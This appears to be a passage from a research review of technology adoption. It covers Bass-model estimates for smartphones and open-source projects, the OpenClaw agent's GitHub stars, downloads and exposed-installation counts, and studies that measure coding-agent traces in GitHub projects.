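Cho's interpretation of his estimates is not always reliable. He writes that the innovation effect in developed countries was highest for iOS because people there chose the iPhone of their own accord, but his estimate of p is higher for Android. His interpretation may fit the iPhone's early reputation, but the estimates do not support it.

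He then added a third coefficient, for the influence of each platform's users on sales of the other. Android's growth appeared to reduce iPhone sales slightly, while the iPhone's growth appeared to help Android. He suggests that the iPhone created a market that benefited makers of Android phones. The result is plausible, but the new coefficient changed the others a great deal. In developing countries, Android's q fell from 0.378 to 0.183, and that of iOS rose from 0.162 to 0.406. The share of variation that the Android equation explained rose only from 98.6% to 99.4%, so two models that fit almost equally well produced very different estimates of how much Android buyers imitated one another.

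### Open-source software

Open-source programs have no sales, so researchers have measured their adoption in other ways. In *Innovation Diffusion in Open Source Software* (2014), Bloemen, Amrit and colleagues counted how many packages depended on each library, a piece of code that other programs reuse. They used the package database of Gentoo, a version of Linux, which records the libraries each program needs. When a program begins to depend on a library, its developers have in effect adopted it. The number of packages depending on a given library followed a Bass curve. Imitation drove most of the adoption of low-level libraries, while innovation (p) drove most of the adoption of multimedia libraries. One possible reason is that developers add a video library when their program has to play video, whatever other developers are doing. Like the count by Robbes and colleagues, this method measures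 adoption by software projects, so it suits developer tools better than programs such as OpenClaw.

Downloads are the more common measure. Whitmore, Choi and Arzrumtsyan (2009), in *Open Source Software*, studied eMule, a file-sharing program that was then the most downloaded project ever on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software. Their data covered about 440 million downloads, counted monthly from May 2002 to September 2008. They fitted a logistic curve, in which all growth comes from existing users. It explained 99.8% of the variation in the running total, but it implied almost 8 million downloads before the first month, when there had been none. The Bass model starts from zero and fitted the monthly figures slightly better.

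Whitmore and colleagues concluded that marketing drives the early growth of open-source projects and that community size matters later. The claim about marketing goes beyond the evidence. No logistic curve can start from zero, so the curve's failure to fit shows only that some people found eMule without the influence of earlier users, perhaps through a news story or on SourceForge. They had no data on eMule's marketing, and they counted even a message board post as marketing.

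They estimate p at 0.00165 and q at 0.0686 a month, which means imitation accounts for more new downloads than p does after about ten months, and for about 91% of downloads over the program's life. They also simulated doubling p for the first ten months, which added 29 million downloads by September 2008, compared with 19 million from a permanent 25% increase in p. In the model, an early burst of publicity can therefore have a lasting effect, but they did not observe this in practice.

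The fitted ceiling for eMule was 529 million downloads, but the number of users could be much smaller because one person can download the program many times. Israeli and Feitelson's *Success of Open Source Projects* found that eMule's downloads rose after practically every new release from 2004 on. Publicity might explain this, but so might existing users downloading the update, in which case a steady group of users would look like a stream of new adopters.

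Israeli and Feitelson sorted SourceForge projects by the pattern of their monthly downloads and found six types:

- downloads that keep growing, sometimes levelling off later
- peaks at each new release
- steady downloads whatever the release schedule
- a limited period of popularity
- a gradual decline
- dead projects, with hardly any downloads

The limited period of popularity looks most like a complete Bass curve, but it can have several causes. A rival may have replaced the project, or it may have gone out of fashion, as happened to Tux Racer, a penguin-sledging game with 2.3 million downloads. Downloads of the graphics toolkit OpenSceneGraph collapsed around November 2004 because the project had moved to its own website, so a researcher looking only at SourceForge would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

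A download total also may not show whether a project succeeded. Israeli and Feitelson compare two projects with nearly equal totals. One has 1,000 downloads at its first release and almost none afterwards, and the other has 20 a month for four years. They would call the first a failure and the second probably a success. More than half of the 145,000 projects then on SourceForge had never been downloaded. Researchers who fit Bass curves choose projects with enough data to fit, so the published estimates for open-source software, like those for consumer goods, are based on those that survived.

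In *Project Life Cycles in Open-Source Software*, Das, Ieroshenko and colleagues (2026) used a third measure, the number of developers who contribute code each month. Their unit is the developer-month, so someone who contributes in ten different months counts ten times. The ceiling m is the total number of developer-months a project will ever receive. They fitted the model to 23 projects, and two of the fits failed outright, one with a negative p and the other with a negative q.

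Their data include a series for Kubernetes, a major developer tool that runs software across many computers. The series covers June 2014 to January 2026, and the fitted curve has p at 0.00464 and q at 0.02233 a month. The curve reaches 14% of estimated lifetime contributions in mid-2016, 31% in mid-2018, 51% in mid-2020 and 81% in mid-2024. It rises fastest after about 4.9 years, in spring 2019. Contributors had put in 20,949 developer-months by January 2026, or 88% of the estimated lifetime total.

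This is a record of work on Kubernetes, and it may differ a lot from the number of companies that use it. For example, the fitted number of contributors to the data-analysis library pandas peaked around the end of 2019, but Das and colleagues count 2.8 billion downloads of pandas in a recent six-month period. Many of those downloads were probably automatic, but they do not suggest that pandas is in decline.

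Das and colleagues tested their forecasts by refitting the model to the first 75% of each project's history. They found that most projections barely changed, and named PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as the exception. The Shape of Code's *Estimating Open source project lifecycle using the Bass model* (2026) repeated the test and found less agreement. For the mathematics library NumPy, the curves fitted to the full and partial histories were further apart than for pandas, the paper's main example, and for some other projects they agreed much less.

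The fitted peaks may explain the results. The first 75% of pandas's history runs to about month 149, well after its peak at month 125. For NumPy it ends at about month 217, before the peak at month 261. For PyTorch it ends almost exactly at the peak. As in the previous section, the ceiling is hard to estimate from data that stop before the peak. So the test is likely to give good results for projects that have already peaked, where a forecast is least needed.

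### Whether adoption has sped up

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, tested the common claim that new products spread faster than old ones, using data on 31 electrical household goods in the United States between 1923 and 1996. He measured speed by how long a product took to go from one level of ownership to a higher one, and estimated the speeds and ownership ceilings of all the products together.

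Going from 10% to 90% of its ceiling took an estimated 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946, and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. This is the increase in speed of about 2% a year that Peres and colleagues report. Almost all of it came from people having more money to spend, changes in the population and a different mix of products. Products with competing standards, such as PCs and video recorders, appeared only late in the period and spread faster than others once they had reached 5% of households. Products that needed large investments in infrastructure, such as television and mobile phones, also spread faster, though some of them came earlier. After Van den Bulte accounted for these factors, no trend remained, so he saw no need to suppose that people had become more willing to try new things.

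Research on successive generations of a technology, described in Muller and Peres's history of the field, seems to point the other way. It covered 39 generations in 12 markets, including television, video game consoles and computers, and p and q changed from one generation to the next only in steel-making. The average wait before takeoff, by contrast, fell from 17 years for products launched before 1940 to 3.7 years for those launched between 1940 and 1980, and to about 1.6 years for those launched after 1980.

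The two results are compatible. A comparison within one market leaves out most of the change in the mix of products, one of the causes Van den Bulte identified. He also measured speed only after a product had reached 5% of households, so his measure excludes most of the time before takeoff.

The research on generations suggests that the wait became shorter over time because new products became affordable sooner and people learned about them more easily. The price of DVD players, for example, fell from $500 to $250 within two years of their launch in 1997, while the price of video recorders rose for several years in the 1970s before it fell. However, the statistical test did not measure affordability or access to information, so these are plausible explanations rather than findings.

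Smartphones fit the older trend fairly well. If that trend had continued after 1980, a product that reached 5% of households in 2008 would have taken 2.0 to 2.5 years to go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, depending on whether speed grows by a fixed percentage or a fixed amount each year. Cho's estimates for developed countries imply 2.2 years for Android and 3.4 for iOS. Extending the trend to 2025 gives 1.4 to 2.1 years. This is a long extrapolation from household goods to software, but it gives a rough idea of how fast an agent would have to spread to beat the historical trend.

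Recent open-source projects appear to have sped up much more than that. Das and colleagues estimate a q between 0.017 and 0.039 a month for the ten projects whose records begin before 2017. Their eight usable fits for projects that began in 2020 or later give a q between 0.048 and 0.147. LangChain, a toolkit for building programs on top of AI models, has the highest q, and its contributions reach half their estimated lifetime total after 16 months.

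This difference could be real, since many developers turned to AI at the same time. It could also come from the downward drift in q that Van Den Bulte and Lilien measured, because the newer projects have two to six years of data and the older ones have ten to twenty-four. Data from a young project cannot yet show whether it will last for decades. Fits using only the first three years of data from the older projects would separate the two explanations, but Das and colleagues do not report them.

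### Years to 10% and 50%

The figures in the table below come from the previous section's formulas where researchers fitted a Bass curve, and from interpolation between dated figures for Explorer and smartphone sales. Explorer's times are counted from January 1996, when it already had about 5% of use, and Netscape's from its commercial release. The last column is the safest to compare because it does not depend on a launch date. Small differences between it and the other columns come from rounding.

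The percentages are shares of different things. For Explorer, 50% of the ceiling means half of all browsing, while for Kubernetes it means half of the work that developers will ever put into it. Most cases took between two and four and a half years to go from 10% to 50% of their ceilings. Only Netscape, LangChain and Android in developing countries took less than two years. The web was small when Netscape spread, LangChain's figure is based on a short record, and Android arrived in countries where people already had mobile phones.

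| What spread, and the unit | Source | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | From 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape, share of web visits | Behlendorf; Cunningham | before release | under 0.6 | under 0.8 |
| Internet Explorer, share of browser use | U.S. Department of Justice | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Smartphones, share of phones sold worldwide | Cho | – | – | about 5 |
| Android, developed countries, share of subscribers | Cho | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
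| iOS, developed countries, share of subscribers | Cho | 3.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Android, developing countries, share of subscribers | Cho | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| iOS, developing countries, share of subscribers | Cho | 5.6 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| eMule, share of lifetime downloads | Whitmore and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Kubernetes, share of lifetime developer-months | Das and colleagues | 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
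| LangChain, share of lifetime developer-months | Das and colleagues | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Household goods that reached 5% in 1946, share of ceiling | Van den Bulte | – | – | 6.9 |
| Household goods that reached 5% in 1980, share of ceiling | Van den Bulte | – | – | 3.5 |
| Average p and q from past studies, share of ceiling | Sultan and colleagues | 2.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

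## Stars, downloads and installations of open agent frameworks

LangChain, the fastest open-source project in the table above, took about eleven months to go from 10% to 50% of its estimated lifetime contributions. OpenClaw's GitHub stars went from 10% to 50% of their final total in under three weeks, if that total is close to the roughly 390,000 it had in October 2026. A star is GitHub's version of a "like", which anyone with an account can give with a click. Stars are public and easy to date, so most claims about OpenClaw's speed are based on them. Package downloads and counts of running installations measure use more closely, but the published figures for them differ enormously.

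### OpenClaw's star record

OpenClaw drew little attention in its first two months. According to BestHub's *When OpenClaw Overtook React*, it reached 1,000 stars on January 24, 2026, gained 25,310 on January 26 alone, and had 100,000 by January 30. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted 196,000 on February 15, which is consistent with BestHub's figure of 200,000 a day later.

OpenClaw had 224,000 GitHub stars against 218,000 for the Linux kernel, according to Tianzhou's post *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project*. About a week later it had 250,000 and had passed React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, according to Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub*. Neither post is dated, but *Governance by Design* (2026) gives 250,000 stars for March, and an article from the technology publisher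 O'Reilly, written before March 19, describes React as already overtaken. OpenClaw therefore probably passed React between March 1 and March 19.

Later counts come from *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* and ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an automated news digest. The last column below gives a range where a source names only the month.

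| Date | Stars | Source | New stars a day since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | 0 | first publication | – |
| January 24, 2026 | 1,000 | BestHub | 16 |
| January 30 | 100,000 | BestHub | 16,500 |
| February 15 | 196,000 | Willison | 6,000 |
| March 1–19 | 250,000 | Tianzhou | 1,700–3,900 |
| May | 360,000 | *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* | 1,200–2,600 |
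| August 26 | 388,000 | GitHub | 240–320 |
| October 2 | 390,000 | ClawBeat | about 50 |

From launch until it passed React, OpenClaw gained an average of 2,200 to 2,600 stars a day. It then gained about 800 a day until August 26, mostly in the spring. The software company Panto puts its April total at more than 350,000, so the sharpest slowdown came after that month.

For comparison, React gained roughly 33 stars a day over two years. *The Fault in Our Stars* (Koch, Klein and Johns, 2024) recorded 216,885 stars for it on January 5, 2024, and it had 243,000 just before OpenClaw overtook it. By September 2026, OpenClaw was gaining stars at a rate much closer to a mature project's than to its own in February.

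An account can star a project only once, so the total behaves like cumulative adoption in the Bass model and must level off once most interested people have starred it. A curve fitted to the table would put the ceiling a little above 390,000. Ceilings fitted this close to the last observation are often wrong, but these data run far past the peak in new stars, so the estimate would be reasonable, though only as a ceiling on stars. Other signs of attention also fell. Plushcap's *OpenClaw* shows that mentions in technology companies' blogs dropped from a peak of 575 a week to between 33 and 107 a week in the four weeks to October 18.

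Work on the project and downloads did not slow down in the same way. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, reports that 933 people contributed to the version released on August 30, 569 of them for the first time. Downloads reached their highest level after May. So stars probably slowed because nearly everyone on GitHub who cared about the project had already heard of it, and the slowdown is weak evidence of how many people kept using the program.

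### AutoGPT, LangChain and Hermes Agent

AutoGPT, a program that let a language model work on a goal in a loop, became popular on GitHub before OpenClaw did. O'Reilly's article says it had the same GitHub trajectory in April 2023. AutoGPT's agents then got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up bills for the model, and people soon stopped using it. Star totals don't show this decline, because people who delete a program have no particular reason to withdraw their star. The project survived, and GitHub's blog still features one of its maintainers.

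According to the article, OpenClaw might last longer because newer models can chain tools together and recover from errors, which AutoGPT's models could not do reliably. This is plausible, but the article appeared within weeks of OpenClaw's peak, too early to tell whether users would stay.

By contrast, developers build LangChain into their own programs, so they had a reason to keep it. In the fit by Das and colleagues, contributions to LangChain peaked within 16 months, but as with pandas, a fall in contributions need not mean a fall in use.

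Competition explains part of OpenClaw's slowdown. According to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), Hermes Agent, a rival open agent framework from Nous Research, went from about 6,000 stars to 243,000 in the six months to early September 2026. It gained about 1,300 stars a day while OpenClaw's rate fell from thousands a day to below a hundred. The same person can star both projects, so the two totals can't be added to count people. Even so, interest in open agents overall seems to have held up much better than interest in OpenClaw.

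### What a star records

For *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente emailed the person who had most recently starred each of several thousand popular projects and asked why. Of the 791 who answered, 52.5% wanted to show appreciation, 51.1% wanted a bookmark and 36.7% were using the project or had used it. (People could give several reasons.) If that last share applied to OpenClaw, about 140,000 of its stargazers would be current or past users. The survey is from 2017 and covered established projects, so the true share for a program that went viral in a week may well be lower. The estimate also leaves out everyone who uses OpenClaw without a GitHub account, which should be a large group because people can talk to the program through WhatsApp.

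Borges and Valente also found that 73% of respondents look at a project's star count before using or contributing to it, and that projects tend to gain stars fastest right after their public release.

Koch and colleagues compared stars with downloads for 925,978 packages in three programming languages. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1, the correlation was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and only 0.14 for JavaScript, OpenClaw's ecosystem. They then visited the 100,000 most popular websites, reached about 71% of them, and searched the pages for signs of 58 JavaScript libraries. The number of sites using a library correlated with its stars at 0.61 and with its downloads at 0.63. For these libraries, stars were about as good a guide to use as downloads, though neither was precise. The sample is small and covers code in web pages, which is quite unlike an agent on somebody's laptop.

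GitHub's growth also distorts comparisons across time. Borges and Valente report about 28 million users in 2018, and by January 2023 GitHub had more than 100 million developers. React collected many of its stars from a much smaller population, so the gap between the decade it needed and the months OpenClaw needed overstates the difference in their appeal.

### Fake stars

People can buy stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, from websites and chat groups. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for them in a record of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Their program, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

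- **Low activity.** An account stars one project, does at most one other thing in that project on the same day, and never appears again.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. An algorithm that Facebook used against fake likes finds these groups.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars, about 2% of the total, including 4.93 million through the lockstep pattern. Fake accounts may also star honest projects as camouflage, so He and colleagues kept only projects where more than 10% of all stars were fake and at least one month had more than 50 fake stars, making up over half of that month's total. That left 18,617 projects.

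Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a particular star is genuine, so StarScout was tested indirectly. It flagged 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other researchers had already documented. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of them seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among flagged projects that survived, AI was the most common legitimate subject.

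The data end eleven months before OpenClaw's launch, so they contain no evidence about it. Fake stars from the filtered campaigns made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month, and changing the shape of OpenClaw's curve would take a far larger share. Running StarScout on the project could also flag genuine stars, because someone who opened an account in January 2026 just to star OpenClaw and never used the account again would match the low-activity pattern exactly.

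OpenClaw's contribution counts are also hard to interpret because they partly measure the activity of agents. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, said in a talk reported by the newsletter The AI Corner that more than 18,000 people had opened a total of over 111,000 issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). According to GitHub, some contributors ran automated systems that opened hundreds of pull requests at once, and others copied people's pull requests to build up a reputation.

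### Whether stars bring users

If developers look at stars before choosing software, a high count should bring in more users. Shen and Sood (2026) tested this in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. They randomly picked 100 of 622 new Python packages from the last week of April 2023, all with public GitHub pages. People in their network starred all 100, and they also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages. By the end of the treatment, the median package with stars from the network had 19 more stars than the untreated median, and the median package that also had purchased stars had 69 more.

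Neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the packages left alone, either one month later or at four further checks over the next four months. There was no effect on copies of the code, bug reports or proposed changes either.

In a second experiment they inflated download counts with a script that downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times in June 2023. Another 19,102 packages served as the comparison. The extra downloads did not lead to more genuine ones. Afterwards the treated packages grew slightly more slowly than the comparison packages, by 0.2 downloads a day at the median.

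Shen and Sood stress that their interventions were small, which they chose for ethical reasons because package owners had not agreed to take part. Twenty or seventy stars may do nothing for an unknown package, while 200,000 stars get a project widely covered on technology sites. Downloads are also so uneven that the second experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 83% or more in the average, although it was much more sensitive to changes in the median. Sellers of fake stars work at a larger scale and for longer than these experiments did. But the results fit a statistical model by He and colleagues, which found that fake stars attracted a few genuine ones for up to two months, at about a fifth of the rate that genuine stars did, and then had a negative effect.

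In Shen and Sood's ordinary download records, a package's past downloads by people predict its later ones, but this relationship disappeared when they added downloads at random. The Bass model is fitted to ordinary records, and it attributes growth that rises with the number of past adopters to q, the imitation coefficient. Some of that growth may have another cause that raises both early and late adoption, such as a good product or a fashionable subject. A high q fitted to OpenClaw's stars or downloads would therefore not prove that its users brought in other users.

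The experiments also do not show that q is zero, because they changed a number on a web page without changing how many people used the package or talked about it. Engineers at Microsoft were more likely to try Copilot CLI when nearby colleagues were using it, which is a much richer influence than a number on a page. If OpenClaw spreads by imitation, the group-chat demonstrations that Steinberger describes in his talk are a more likely route than its star count.

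### Package downloads

People can install OpenClaw from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, which counts every download. Steinberger said weekly downloads fell to about 835,000 in May 2026 and later peaked at 4.7 million. He blamed the fall on Anthropic, which had given him about a day's notice that OpenClaw users could no longer run the agent on their Claude subscriptions.

The AI Corner treated the peak as 4.7 million people. The foundation that maintains OpenClaw made a larger claim in its launch announcement, where OpenClaw described "4.5 million new claws being born every week". That rate would mean about 18 million new installations a month. *Governance by Design* estimated just over 2 million monthly active users in the spring, but that figure was inferred from GitHub traffic and package downloads and is no more reliable than they are.

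Updates explain much of the gap. Koch and colleagues note that registry counts don't distinguish new installations from updates or tests, and that automated systems download packages again each time they rebuild software. OpenClaw was updated unusually often. Rudolph reports 106 releases in 230 days, or one every 2.2 days. An installation that fetched every release would have downloaded the package about 3.2 times a week, so 1.4 million such installations could produce 4.5 million weekly downloads with no new users.

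Rudolph also reports that the project then went nearly seven weeks without a release, until August 30. Existing users had little reason to download the package again then, so the weekly download counts for July and August should be a better guide to new installations than June's. npm's counts are public, so anyone could compare them.

Download counts can also miss users. Amplifying, which tracks the use of coding agents, reports that Claude Code's npm downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million a week in late April 2026. Anthropic had started recommending other ways to install it, and Amplifying does not think the number of users fell.

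### Scans for running installations

A security company can look for OpenClaw by sending requests to public internet addresses and checking which ones reply like an OpenClaw installation. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a count based on the title of the program's control page under its two earlier names. Other companies used other methods. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports a count by SecurityScorecard, and the security company Penligent collects several more. In a Claw Times interview, Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys live. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives a later and stricter figure.

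| Date in 2026 | Reachable installations | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys, by page title |
| January 27 – February 8 | over 30,000 | Bitsight |
| February 12 | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
| later | over 220,000 | SecurityScorecard's live dashboard |
| late March | almost 500,000 | Maor, live search of Censys |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Censys, by replies to active probes |

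The last two figures come from the same company's data, within days of each other, but differ by a factor of eight. The larger one is probably an overcount. The broad search behind it may have matched pages that only resembled OpenClaw, counted machines with several addresses more than once, or included machines that had gone offline. The 63,070 machines all answered on the day, so that figure is more reliable. CyberDesserts thinks that warnings led some owners to take their installations off the public internet after February, which could explain a gradual fall but hardly the loss of seven-eighths in a few days. Maor's search had also shown 230,000 a week earlier, so the real number would have had to double and then collapse. The larger figure is still in circulation, and *ASTELD* (2026), published in August, repeats it.

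Even a perfect scan would miss most private users. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to Censys, so scans can't see a copy on a home laptop. O'Reilly's article describes the default as open to any network, but a home router would usually hide such a copy too. Scans find people who run the agent on a rented server or have opened it to the internet, often by mistake, and those people are unlikely to be typical. Nobody knows what fraction of users they are, so 63,070 cannot be scaled up to a total. The number can also overstate active use, because a server keeps answering after its owner has lost interest.

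### Use in China

In China, where people call OpenClaw "the lobster", the public evidence is more about attention than use. By August 31, 2026, 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, said interest in OpenClaw had nearly died out before version 2.0 came out. It partly blamed an installation process that suited enthusiasts but gave ordinary users too many settings to understand. Chinese companies are still involved, and OpenClaw's foundation says Tencent supplies full-time maintainers.

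Panto's list of OpenClaw statistics includes the figure of about 700 million users for Baidu's search app. That is the app's audience, not the number of people who run OpenClaw. Putting it beside the number of stars would make Chinese adoption look a thousand times larger than the evidence supports.

### Which measures come nearest to use

| Measure, from nearest to regular use to furthest | Latest figure | Main distortion |
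|---|---|---|
| Installations that answer a probe | 63,070 (March 2026) | misses private computers, includes abandoned servers |
| People who have opened an issue or pull request | over 18,000 (mid-2026) | covers only a small, technical group; automated accounts |
| Weekly downloads | 4.7 million at the peak | updates and automated systems |
| Stars | 390,000 (October 2026) | one click, hardly ever withdrawn |
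| Mentions in company blogs | 33–107 a week (October 2026) | measures what companies write about |

Stars, downloads and installations don't measure how many people use a framework regularly. Researchers can count the marks that coding agents leave in public code, but Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* reports that OpenClaw acts under its owner's identity and leaves nothing that outsiders can attribute to it.

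Only some of the measures allow a comparison with React or Linux. Stars can be used to compare attention on GitHub if the counts cover the same months for each project, as with React's 33 a day. They are a poor guide to the use of Linux, since most of the people who depend on it have never looked at its source code. Downloads favour React, because every automated rebuild of a website that uses it can count again, whereas people install OpenClaw themselves. Probes have no counterpart for Linux, and the nearest for React is Koch and colleagues' search of popular websites, which counts sites rather than machines.

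The fairest comparison would probably be the number of people who contribute code each month, which Das and colleagues used for Kubernetes and LangChain. Unlike the counts for older projects, this one would need to exclude contributors who are running automated accounts. OpenClaw had about 600 contributors on February 15, according to Willison, and almost 3,000 after eight months, according to Steinberger. Its contributors therefore grew about fivefold while its stars roughly doubled.

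## Traces of coding agents in software projects

Unlike OpenClaw, many coding agents mark their work, for example by signing the changes they make. Researchers can search public projects for these marks, which are closer to a record of use than stars or downloads. Robbes and colleagues found them in 22% to 29% of established GitHub projects in February 2026. A follow-up in April found them in 72% to 76% of new projects.

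### How researchers detect an agent

Guidance files are one of the three most important kinds of trace, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). They hold instructions for agents, such as which command runs the tests. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, and dozens of agents read one named AGENTS.md. A guidance file shows that somebody set up an agent, but not that anyone still uses it.

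A commit is a saved set of changes with a message and an author. By default, Claude Code adds a line to the message naming Claude as co-author, and a few agents appear as the author. Other agents, such as Codex, mostly work through pull requests, which researchers can recognise by a label or a branch name that begins with "codex/".

For their main study, Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 detection rules covering 63 agents. They left out ambiguous signs such as a file named CONVENTIONS.md, which the open-source agent Aider recommends for guidance but many projects use for rules meant for people. They checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests, with a few dozen borderline cases.

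A search for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's activity. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million code repositories. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025, but only 28,154 came from the agent's own account. They found 843 commits by Codex, while a separate dataset lists 814,522 of its pull requests. When projects accept a pull request, they often combine its commits into one, which removes the agent's name.

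### Established projects

Robbes and colleagues chose GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code that had been active in the three months before August 29, 2025. By February 21, 2026, 12.1% of the 128,018 projects had agent files or listed them among the files to leave out of the shared code. Another 10.1% had traces only in commits or pull requests, which brings the low estimate to 22.2%.

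The high estimate allows for agent use that leaves no visible trace. Of the projects with agent files, 61% also had agent-assisted commits. Robbes and colleagues assumed that the same share of agent-using projects without agent files would have such commits. The 12,951 projects with traces only in commits would then represent about 21,220 projects that use agents, raising the total to 28.7%.

Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It works only if the two traces are independent, just as the two rounds of trapping must be. Developers who hide their agent's signature may also keep its files private, which would make the estimate too low. If many projects with agent files have stopped using agents, the estimate is too high.

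Agent files were more common in younger projects, appearing in 26.4% of the youngest tenth (about a year old or less) and 8.0% of the oldest tenth (11 years or more). They were also more common in larger projects, appearing in 15.9% of the largest tenth by lines of code and 6.9% of the smallest. But large projects used agents less intensively, and agents rarely took part in more than a fifth of their commits.

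The 20 largest organisations in the sample had agent files in 17.2% of their projects. The share was 2.3% at HashiCorp, 9.9% at Google and 25.8% at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

An October 2025 estimate of adoption was 15% to 19%. Growth seemed to slow that autumn before speeding up again in early 2026. A forecaster fitting an S-curve in December could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a sign that adoption was nearing its ceiling.

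### Projects started after August 2025

The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), applied the same rules to projects created after August 29, 2025. It also measured the older sample again:

| | Older projects, February 2026 | Older projects, April 2026 | New projects, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects in the sample | 128,018 | 127,670 | 12,794 |
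| With agent files, shared or left out | 12.1% | 14.7% | 60.0% |
| With traces only in commits or pull requests | 10.1% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Low estimate | 22.2% | 26.5% | 71.8% |
| High estimate | 28.7% | 32.9% | 76.1% |

New projects also used agents more heavily. Among projects with visible agent files, agents took part in more than a fifth of commits in 41% of new projects and 21% of older ones. In the whole sample, such heavy users make up at least 20% of new projects and at least 2.6% of older ones, so the gap there is probably much wider than twofold.

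The new sample may exaggerate how common agents are. A project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent, so the thresholds may favour projects that use them, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. This bias would be strongest among the youngest projects, because few people write 5,000 lines in a few weeks without help. Consistent with that, about 72% of projects in their first few weeks had agent files, compared with 44% of those about half a year old.

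One developer accounts for 110 of the new projects with agent traces, more than Microsoft does. The number of projects can therefore rise quickly without many new people adopting agents.

The latest count, from October 16, 2026, covers only popular projects. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars and found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of 26.3% of them. The share was 59.6% among the 89 with the most stars. Including other formats, such as Copilot's instruction files, 29.1% of all the projects had at least one. The difference between the 26.3% and the 14.7% in the table doesn't measure growth in adoption, because the populations differ and the 26.3% covers only two file names.

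Counts of the files rose much faster. A rough search by Robbes and colleagues in October 2025 found 37,500 files named AGENTS.md and 110,000 named CLAUDE.md. A year later, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reported about 1.1 million and 870,000. A project can have several of these files or be a copy of another project.

### What the counts miss and what they overstate

The clearest risk of over-counting comes from projects that tried an agent and gave it up, because a single signed commit since January 2025 counts as adoption. About 35% of the older projects with agent files had no detectable agent commits in February, and 22% had never changed their agent files after adding them.

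To check for abandonment, Robbes and colleagues looked at 500 projects whose share of agent-assisted commits had fallen from the highest levels to zero. Half of them had added or edited an agent file after the drop, so they were probably still using the agent. The other half may have stopped, but the study still counts them as adopters. Nobody has measured how common abandonment is across all projects.

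The studies can also overstate how much work agents did. When an agent opens a pull request, the studies count all the commits that the pull request's author made in it as the agent's work, although that person may have written some of them alone.

The studies also under-count agents for other reasons. Codex does not sign its commits, and Claude Code users can turn its signature off. Some developers commit the agent's work themselves or keep its files in a separate repository. The detection rules miss some agents, and the studies cover only public code. Robbes and colleagues expect use to be higher in companies, which often pay for employees' subscriptions.

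Among projects with rules for commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.5% ban crediting AI, while only 59 projects require it. For pull requests, the balance is reversed, with 5.8% requiring people to disclose AI use and 1.9% prohibiting it. Projects that use agents equally can therefore leave very different traces.

Indirect evidence also suggests hidden use. The median commit without agent traces added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly started writing so much more, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. They think their figures are more likely too low than too high. This seems right for the older sample but is less certain for the new one, because its projects were selected for fast growth.

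### Why new projects raise the overall share

New software projects can start with a coding agent, while older ones have to change how they work to adopt one. Khosravani and Mockus looked at 100 projects with instruction files for GitHub Copilot and found two clusters, one that added the file within six days of starting and one that added it years later. Microsoft's .NET runtime added it after about 24 years. Nineteen of 28 projects adopted the open-source agent OpenHands within a month of their creation.

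Coding agents are easy to adopt at the start of a project because there is no existing code to break, no group of maintainers has to agree on new rules, and the agent needs less unwritten knowledge about the project. Lack of such knowledge was the main obstacle in an earlier study of 19 developers that Robbes and colleagues cite. Subject matter also plays a part, because many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents. "openclaw" is among their common topic labels, though it indicates a project's subject rather than which agent wrote its code.

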